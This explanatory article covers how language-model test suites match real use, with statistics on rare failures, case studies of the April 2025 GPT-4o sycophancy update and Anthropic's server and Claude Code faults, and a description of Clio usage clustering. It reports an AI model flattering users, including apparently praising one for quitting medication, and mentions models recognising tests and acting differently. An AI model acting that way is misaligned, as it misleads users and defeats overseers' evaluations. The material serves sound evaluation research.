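# Test coverage for deployed language models: do the tests match real use, and how are the gaps found?

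## What test coverage means for a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to what users type. Companies use these models in chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service systems, and test each new model before releasing it. Test coverage is the extent to which those tests represent what matters in the model's use. A coverage gap is a kind of request, situation, behaviour or product setting that matters in use but that the tests omit or barely cover.

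Before release, a team commonly runs a candidate model on an evaluation suite, which is the team's whole collection of tests and their grading rules. Each test supplies an input, which may be one question, a conversation that stops just before the model's turn, or a task that the model must carry out in many steps with tools, such as editing files or searching the web (agentic use). A grader, either a person or another model, labels whether the model's reply shows a given fault. The misbehaviour rate is the share of replies labelled as having that fault, which developers often state per 100,000 replies. The team compares the candidate's rates with those of the model already in service and decides whether to release the candidate, retrain it or add a safeguard.

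Some of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed, usually public sets of questions with a scoring rule. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys the common ones. MMLU and RACE count how often a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question, code benchmarks run the programs that the model writes, and GAIA checks whether it finishes a whole task. Developers publish the results, usually as a single number per benchmark. The paper criticises such numbers because they summarise one fixed dataset and do not give the chance of failure for people who send a different mix of requests.

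No test suite can contain every possible input. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 100 possible 20-token messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, described the same obstacle for ordinary programs and added that a one-bit difference in the input may separate a run that works from one that fails. Small changes can also affect language models. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an experiment in which Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting of prompts but not their meaning, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, moved by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may well be steadier, but passing a test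 with one version of a prompt still doesn't guarantee passing it with another.

A team has to sort inputs into kinds and test a selection from each. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the kinds and deciding how many tests to run for each.

### From lines of code to patterns of use

In ordinary software engineering, "test coverage" usually means code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that ran at least once during the tests. A tool can compute it automatically and show which code no test has run. *An assessment of operational coverage as both an adequacy and a selection criterion* (Miranda and Bertolino, 2017) describes three decades of dispute over whether high coverage means good tests, and cites a large 2014 experiment that found a test suite with high coverage is not necessarily effective.

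Code coverage is close to useless for a language model. The network runs more or less the same code for every prompt, but with different numbers passing through it. A handful of trivial questions would bring coverage near 100 per cent and reveal almost nothing about the model's behaviour.

A more useful precursor is the operational profile, an idea from software reliability engineering. An operational profile lists the things users do with a system and gives a probability for each. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories developed the idea with colleagues in a 1987 book, and Musa (1993), *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, turned it into a systematic procedure. Musa (1999) gives the example of a telephone call-forwarding product, in which an answered voice call with no pager has probability 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17, and a fax call 0.15, with other cases bringing the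 total to 1. The full list of possible runs is usually too long to write down, so engineers group runs that involve similar processing, as the encyclopedia article *Software Reliability Theory* explains.

Testers then choose test cases in proportion to those probabilities. Musa argued that this way, when schedules slip and testing stops early, the operations people use most will at least have received the most testing.

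The profile can also correct code coverage. Miranda and Bertolino give a toy program with nine pieces of code, three of them heavily used, three moderately and three rarely. The first test runs four pieces, none of them heavily used, so ordinary coverage is 44.4 per cent. When the pieces are weighted 9, 3 and 1 by level of use, coverage drops to 20.5 per cent. In trials on three standard text and file utilities, with 500 randomly generated profiles for each, weighted coverage was more closely related than ordinary coverage to the chance that the next user-like test would pass.

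All this depends on an accurate operational profile, which engineers could get wrong even for systems with a bounded list of functions. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Labs account of testing a large industrial system, reports that reliability in the beta test differed from the prediction and attributes the difference to the profile.

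Test coverage is harder still to define for a general-purpose assistant, because no specification lists its functions and users keep inventing new ones. The nearest equivalent to Musa's profile is the usage distribution, which is the share of production traffic that each kind of request makes up. Production traffic is the requests real users send to a released model, together with the model's replies. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) shows how a team might estimate the usage distribution. The team uses features that predict difficulty to divide requests into kinds that do not overlap, counts how many requests in a usage log fall into each, and calculates an interval for each share that narrows as the log grows. The method needs a log, and normally only the company that runs a commercial assistant has one. Outside researchers work from public datasets, and Zhao regards a public dataset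 as a proxy until someone has established how it relates to the use in question. Company logs have limits too, since important groups of requests may be sparse in them and privacy rules restrict what analysts can read.

### Where gaps open

Topic is the most obvious dimension of coverage. A test suite heavy with mathematics and programming may contain little about tenancy disputes or the side effects of medicines. Language is another dimension, because a good result in English may not carry over to Bengali. Conversation length matters because earlier replies shape later ones, so a suite of single questions will not reveal a fault that builds up over eighty turns. Tools change the kind of failure that is possible, because a model with access to the file system can wrongly delete files rather than only give bad advice about deleting them.

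Product settings are easier to overlook. The same model behaves differently depending on its system prompt (standing instructions that the deploying company writes and users usually don't see), whether it has memory of past conversations, and which filters are applied. Zhao counts all of these as part of the system being tested, along with document retrieval and the routing that decides which model answers. Changing any of them can make earlier test results out of date, even if the model stays the same.

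Coverage also depends on which behaviours the grader checks. A test suite may include a realistic conversation about a user's bank statement but grade the reply only for arithmetic, when the fault that matters is disclosing someone else's account details. Comparing test inputs with user inputs won't reveal this gap, because the inputs match.

These dimensions multiply. With 50 topics, 20 languages, 4 bands of conversation length, 5 sets of tools and 10 product settings, there are 200,000 combinations, and grading 30 behaviours in each makes 6 million things to test. A team can cover every topic and every language and still have no test of a long conversation in Portuguese about medication with memory switched on. A coverage percentage also means little without the list of kinds behind it, because a suite that covers nearly all of a coarse list may cover only a small part of a finer one.

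These shares also change over time. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers trained or tested a model on and the inputs it now receives. It can create a gap in a test suite even when the suite itself hasn't changed. This can happen when new users arrive, a product adds a feature, or people discover a use the developer had not planned for.

### Two aims that need different samples

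Musa and Ackerman distinguished two functions of system testing in 1989. One is to establish that the software works well enough to pass to the next stage, and the other is to find the inputs on which it fails so that someone can fix the faults. Zhao makes the same distinction for language models and argues that the two functions need different tests.

To estimate how often users will encounter a failure, a team needs a representative sample, in which each kind of input appears about as often as it does in production traffic. The following figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

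| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Share of suite | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 60% | 10% | 8% |
| Writing help | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Hazardous chemistry | 10% | 80% | 1% |

The failure rate for users is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1, or 5.5 per cent. The rate in the suite is 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8 per cent. Every measurement in the suite is correct, but the overall rate is too low by a factor of three because most of the tests are of the kind where the model does best.

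The error can also reverse a release decision. Suppose a candidate model fails on 9 per cent of everyday advice, 2 per cent of writing help and 0.5 per cent of hazardous chemistry. The failure rate on the test suite would fall from 1.8 to 1.5 per cent, while the failure rate for users would rise from 5.5 to 6.05 per cent.

If the team knows each kind's share of traffic, it can correct the total by weighting the failure rates by those shares, which brings it back to 5.5 percent. The corrected total is less precise, however. With 1,000 tests split as in the table, only 100 concern everyday advice, and the margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points either way, compared with 1.4 for a representative sample of the same size. Weighting also cannot help with a kind that has no tests, because there is no failure rate to weight.

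Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found the same effect with real scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, scored 90.9 per cent on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2 per cent on another. If four-fifths of a user's questions were like those in the first set and the rest like those in the second, the model would succeed on about 84 per cent of them. With the opposite mix, it would succeed on about 62 per cent. These mixes are hypothetical, as were those in the original experiment, and nobody had measured how real users divide their questions.

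Finding severe failures requires a stress test, which uses inputs chosen because they are hard, dangerous or likely to cause failure. Reliability engineers have traditionally been wary of reading too much into the results, on the view that a long list of rare bugs is a poor measure of the service people receive. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of these faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

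The argument is sound for the question it addresses, but it applies only partly to a widely used assistant. A fault that one user would encounter once in 5,000 years would occur about 200 times a year among a million users. Some failures are also serious enough to matter even when they are rare. Miranda and Bertolino themselves recommend testing by usage profile for cases where safety is not an issue.

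A stress test can also find failures that a representative sample would almost certainly miss. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a person in danger, and that the model gives a harmful reply to a tenth of those requests and to no others. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. A representative sample of 1,000 requests will contain about one from a person in danger, and has a better than one-in-three chance of containing none. Fifty tests written for that situation would have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing the fault. They would show a failure rate of around 10 per cent, but estimating how often users are affected would also require knowing that such requests make up 1 in 1,000.

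Importance sampling can serve both aims. The team deliberately draws failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use, records how much more often, and scales the results back down to match. This works only if the team knows the probability with which it drew each input. Prompts written by hand to provoke failures usually have no such probability.

### What a number of tests can rule out

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a share p of its replies, and a team runs n independent tests that match production traffic. Each test has a chance of 1 − p of not showing the behaviour, so the chance that none of them shows it is

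(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 replies, a suite of 1,000 randomly sampled tests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). If the model then handles a million conversations a day, with one reply in each, users will meet the behaviour about 100 times a day. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5 per cent would take about 30,000 tests. For much rarer behaviours, teams need methods other than plain sampling.

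The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, so a team that sees no failures in n tests can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read a report of zero complications. They credit the rule to Hanley and give it for n above 30. With zero failures in 1,000 tests, the rate could still be up to 0.3 per cent, or 300 per 100,000, which is thirty times the rate in the example above.

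Even this modest bound rests on assumptions that language-model tests often break. It assumes that the responses are independent, but Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can hold much less information than 2,000 independent ones. If a suite of 1,000 tests consists of 100 scenarios, each in ten paraphrases that pass or fail together, then n is 100 and the bound is 3 per cent. The bound also assumes that the tests match real use. *TEL'M* (2024) lists a mismatch between test data and expected use among the common faults of language-model testing, along with having too few test cases. Adding more cases from the wrong mix does not fix the mismatch. Finally, the model must behave in the test as it does in service, which is in doubt if it shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested.

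### When the grader cannot detect the fault

The formulas so far assume that the grader labels every reply correctly. When it misses a fault, the test is recorded as a pass, even though the suite included an input on which the model failed. If the grader catches only half of the faults, the measured rate is half the true one, and the bound after a clean run doubles to 6/n. If it catches none, even a million clean results set no bound on the true rate.

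False alarms also matter when faults are rare. If 100,000 replies contain 10 real faults, a grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of good replies will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Unless someone reads the flagged replies to find the real faults, the measured fault rate will be about 100 times too high.

Human graders can also miss errors. Zhao describes work by Zhou and colleagues on several families of models, in which versions adapted to follow instructions gave more correct answers but also more plausible wrong ones. Human participants overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. Model graders have known biases, such as favouring longer replies or text like their own output. Checking that two graders agree is a weak safeguard, because graders with the same bias will make the same mistakes. Zhao recommends having experts audit a subset of cases, spread across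 the important kinds of request, and accounting for the grader's measured error rate in the final estimate.

An audit of that sort still checks only for faults that someone has already defined. If the grader is instructed to look for factual errors and needless refusals, a model that has begun to flatter its users could pass on every one of ten thousand conversations, even if they exactly match the proportions of real traffic.

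## Three incidents in which users noticed faults that tests missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released a model with almost exactly that fault, an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and praised them excessively. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update did well in OpenAI's tests, but users were complaining within days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two similar experiences over the next year, first with the servers that run its models and then with its coding tool. Both companies published accounts of what they had tested and missed. The accounts leave out most of the raw results, and each company was describing its own mistakes, but they give more detail than outsiders usually get.

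### An update that flattered users

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers try many small changes to the training separately, then combine them and test the resulting model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's replies and high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

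OpenAI then checked the combined model in several ways. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts without any users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mainly with malicious users but also included high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with users still on the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two side-by-side replies users preferred, and how people used the product.

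The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the replies of this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Managers had favourable numbers and no measurements to support the concerns, and they released the model to everyone on 24 and 25 April.

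Users soon posted examples. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that the idea had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) cites a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user that it was proud of them for deciding to come off their medication. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

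OpenAI's release process had no test that tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec, a public rulebook for its models, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" two weeks before the release (OpenAI, 2025). One rule in that section is that the facts in an answer should not change with the way the user phrases the question. In one of the section's sample conversations, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku that does not follow the traditional syllable pattern, and the bad reply praises it without mentioning this. OpenAI could have turned either the rule or the conversation into a test. It could have asked the same factual question from two opposed points of view and compared the answers, or submitted flawed poems and business plans and counted how often the model pointed out the flaw. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

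The A/B test had a different weakness. Its inputs were real requests from ChatGPT users, but it measured what users liked, and people tend to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, in which participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training and judged the result with the same kind of data, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in the test.

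After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early.

Going back to the earlier version did not entirely remove the problem. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the updates that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had just called too sycophantic. Comparing a candidate model with the one in service does not reveal faults they share. A model could become slightly more flattering with each of five updates without any one comparison showing a large change.

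By August 2025 OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on a fixed set of conversations that resemble production traffic and could provoke a bad reply. Lower scores are better, and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, 64 per cent below the 0.145 of its predecessor, the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69 per cent less common among free users of the new model and 75 per cent less common among paying users. The two sets of results roughly agree, which is a good sign for the offline test. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced the test results, all of these figures leave out any flattery that it misses.

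Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI should certainly have had a sycophancy test, but he questioned what it would have shown. Even a clear result might not have stopped the release unless someone had decided beforehand how much flattery was too much.

### Server bugs that benchmarks did not show

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs outside the model that made Claude's replies worse for some users in August and September 2025, while others had normal service. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them.

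On 5 August Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing misrouted many more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent.

Two other bugs appeared in late August. A misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally made the model choose tokens that didn't belong in the reply, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. New code for choosing the next token also exposed an old fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chip. Because of this fault, an operation that should have found the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones.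 A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and an early release to a small "canary" group. None of them clearly showed the degradation. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary complaints until late in the month, when their persistence led the company to investigate. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the team did not immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing.

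A small share of requests can reach a large share of users. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30 per cent chance of meeting the fault. The real requests were not independent, because after one message went to a wrong server, the follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some users had a long run of bad replies. On Google Cloud, the routing error affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests, so a test run there would almost certainly have found nothing.

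Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final answer may therefore record a pass even when Claude made a mistake earlier. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance and can hide a small real drop in quality. The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations had run beforehand and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

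Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from examining many of the bad replies they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic corrected the routing, removed the misconfiguration and replaced the approximate token-finding operation with an exact one. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working server from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for out-of-place characters, which can detect one of the bugs even when the right answer to the user's question is unknown.

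### Product settings in Claude Code

Claude Code is software that gives a model a system prompt, keeps the session history and lets the model edit files and run commands. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to this software that led users to complain about the quality of the work. The service that other companies' programs use to reach the models was unaffected. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April 2026, describes the three changes.

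On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort the model had sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, which Anthropic considered a reasonable tradeoff. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. They could switch back, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind it.

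On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

The faulty change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested external builds. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

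Anthropic calls these idle sessions a "corner case", but the developer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the company's report and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. He is a heavy user, and his habits may be unusual. But the report gives no figure for how often people resume a session after an hour, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its tests left out a rare situation or a common one.

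The last change came on 16 April, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.7 model. A new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and to 100 words in its final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The drop could be due to chance, because a team that runs 20 evaluations can expect about one to show a significant-looking drop by chance, but a matching drop in two models makes this less likely.

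Complaints had begun in early March, and again Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from normal variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before it acted towards editing straight away. Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim she made, but she was working from a large log of real use.

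InfoQ concludes that Anthropic missed all of the problems because its staff used different builds, the idle-session bug needed a particular state, and the evaluation suite was too narrow. That does not explain the effort setting, because internal tests had already shown its drawback. The explanation fits the other two changes better, and Anthropic's remedies are consistent with it. The company planned to have more staff use the exact public build, to run a broad suite on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to give changes that might reduce intelligence longer trial periods and a gradual release.

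Anthropic also later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty idle-session change. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew which change to examine, so the result does not show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on harmless changes.

### Would more test questions have caught the faults?

More questions of the existing kinds would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, because the graders were not checking for it. OpenAI needed a new grading rule more than it needed many new questions. If the old version had flattered users in 10 per cent of suitable conversations and the new one in 20 per cent, grading about 200 conversations with each version would usually have revealed the difference. A larger A/B test would probably have done harm, since it would have measured users' preference for the new version more precisely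 and strengthened the case for releasing it.

More questions could in principle have helped detect the server bugs, but a team would have needed a great many. Suppose that a model answers 80 per cent of benchmark questions correctly and that misrouting spoils every reply it affects. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the score drops to 79.4 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, too wide to detect that drop reliably. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a team would need about 62,000 independent questions in each of two runs, one before the bug and one after. If misrouting spoils only a tenth of the replies it affects, the team would need about 6 million questions per run, or about 16,000 in the worst hour, when 16 per cent of requests were affected.

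A more sensitive measurement can cost much less. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some services disclose a few of these. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of the reply. To compare two versions of a model, they averaged the results of ten requests to each. They tested this on five small open models and 290 altered copies. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating altered models from unaltered ones, the method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions. The margins of error overlap, but checking hourly would cost $0.14 a year with this method and $332 with the algebra test. The method could also detect much smaller alterations,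 in one experiment more than 60 times smaller.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes another cheap method, which uses prompts for which a model is about equally likely to produce either of two next tokens, so that a slight change to the model can alter which is more likely. Daily checks with three samples over 23 days found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services.

Both methods show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. They are also better at detecting faults that affect every request than faults that affect only a few. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong servers, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that any of ten test requests will go to one of those servers. A company can avoid this problem by testing each group of its servers directly, but an outside customer usually cannot.

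The three Claude Code faults differ in whether more test questions would have helped. Enough questions of the right kind could have revealed the effect of the length limit, since detecting a drop from 80 to 77 per cent takes about 2,900 questions for each version of the prompt. However, Anthropic found the drop by using different evaluations, and more questions from the original set might still have missed it. Tests in fresh sessions would have missed the idle-session bug, however many were run. A single test could have caught it by simulating an hour's pause and checking over the next few turns whether the earlier reasoning was still there, provided that the test ran on a build in which nothing suppressed the bug. Measuring the loss at medium effort more precisely would still not have shown Anthropic how users felt about it.

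*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures for which a check was possible but nobody had put one in place. Sycophancy and the idle-session bug were both of the second kind. The paper also classifies 53 per cent of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual review. That percentage is weak evidence about failures in general, because it comes from one researcher's collection of public incidents, and a fault that a company catches before release rarely becomes a public incident.

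### What A/B tests, expert testers and gradual rollouts can find

An A/B test covers whatever its users ask, including uses nobody planned for, but it can miss problems that the company doesn't measure or that take longer than the test to appear. OpenAI acknowledged that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Averages across all users can also hide serious harm to a few, such as people in a mental health crisis. Grading a random sample of replies, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, lets a team look for known kinds of fault that users enjoy or don't notice.

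Expert testers can notice a fault that nobody has defined, and in the GPT-4o case they were the only people to raise a concern before release. But their judgements are hard to weigh against favourable metrics. OpenAI later concluded that it should have paid them more attention, but did not report how often testers had felt similar unease about updates that turned out well. If testers object to most updates, their objections do little to identify the bad ones. A company could check this by recording testers' verdicts before each release and comparing them with later complaints. Employees who use the product for their own work can also test long and interrupted sessions, as long as they have the same build as everyone else.

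In a gradual rollout, a company gives a change to a small share of users, waits, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm and makes the cause easier to identify, because the company can compare users with and without the change. The wait matters because a fault can take days to notice. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o rollout within about a day, and the fault became clear to the company only two days later. Even a slow rollout can miss a fault that grows afterwards, as Anthropic's routing error did when the company changed its load balancing more than three weeks later.

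Rollouts also depend on users noticing and reporting problems. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people working interactively can see a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated pipeline it may go unnoticed until several tasks later. When a bug affects only some sessions, the extra complaints are also hard to see in the total. Suppose 2 in 1,000 sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a bug doubles that rate in the 5 per cent of sessions that users resume after an hour. The overall rate rises only to 2.1 in 1,000, and a company would need about 3.2 million sessions with the change, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. If analysts look only at resumed sessions, the rate rises from 2 to 4 in 1,000, and they need only about 12,000 sessions in each group. But they would have to think of separating sessions by idle time, and a team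 that thought of that before release could have written a test for it.

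## Clio, a system for mapping what users ask

To identify which kinds of use its tests omit, a team needs to know what kinds exist and roughly how common each is. The evaluation suite can't provide this, because it covers only the uses its authors thought of.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains why Anthropic wanted an alternative to having staff read samples of conversations. Users send millions of messages a day, many containing personal or business secrets, and some conversations are distressing to read. Reading a million conversations at a minute each would take one person about nine working years. A sample of 1,000 is manageable, but a reader who saw a rare use only once would have no reason to see it as part of a pattern. Keyword searches and classifiers can process far more text, but they find only what someone has designed them to find.

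Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", has Claude summarise each conversation, then automatically groups similar summaries into clusters. Most staff see only the clusters' names, descriptions and sizes. In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, which Anthropic draws in one of two ways. It can sample conversations directly, so each has the same chance of selection, or it can sample Claude's replies and take the conversations they belong to. The second method favours long conversations because they contain more replies. The two methods give different usage distributions for the same traffic, so a team has to know which one it is using.

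A small model, Claude 3 Haiku in the original version, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it. Tamkin and colleagues call the answers facets. They include the user's overall request, the language, and a rating of how concerning the conversation is. Ordinary code calculates simpler facets, such as the number of turns. The model's instructions are to answer in at most two sentences and leave out names and other identifying details. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a social media caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing, but the summary already changes this to a caption about the benefits of digital marketing.

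An embedding model then converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so Clio can treat each summary as a point in space and measure the distance between any two.

Next, an algorithm called k-means sorts the points into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle. In doing so it tries to make this total as small as possible:

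Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the point for summary i, and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster. A larger k produces finer clusters, and Anthropic may set k in the many thousands. It keeps the exact values secret because people running fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic they can send without forming their own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues found that kinds of conversation blend into one another, so many cluster boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

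A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest ones outside it, so it can choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The caption request went into the cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It first groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude then proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the best category and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to read. Each level has a fixed fraction of the number of clusters in the level below, (n_top/n_base)^(1/(L−1)), where n_top and n_base are the numbers of clusters at the top and bottom and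 L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the fraction is one-tenth, so the middle level has 100.

Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts can then browse the clusters as a tree or two-dimensional map and colour them by another facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish.

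Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, $45 of it for the first reading by the small model. The estimate assumes that conversations average 1,000 tokens. Sessions with a coding agent can be many times longer and would cost correspondingly more.

### How far to trust the clusters

To test Clio on data with known answers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 broad categories. Clio summarised and clustered them without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94 per cent of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7 per cent in Georgian to 95.4 per cent in English. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to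 Claude's evasiveness about such material and partly to overlapping categories.

The 94 per cent is encouraging for broad topics. However, Clio received the list of categories before the last step, so the figure doesn't measure how well Clio finds categories by itself. The categories also averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test is a poor guide to rare uses.

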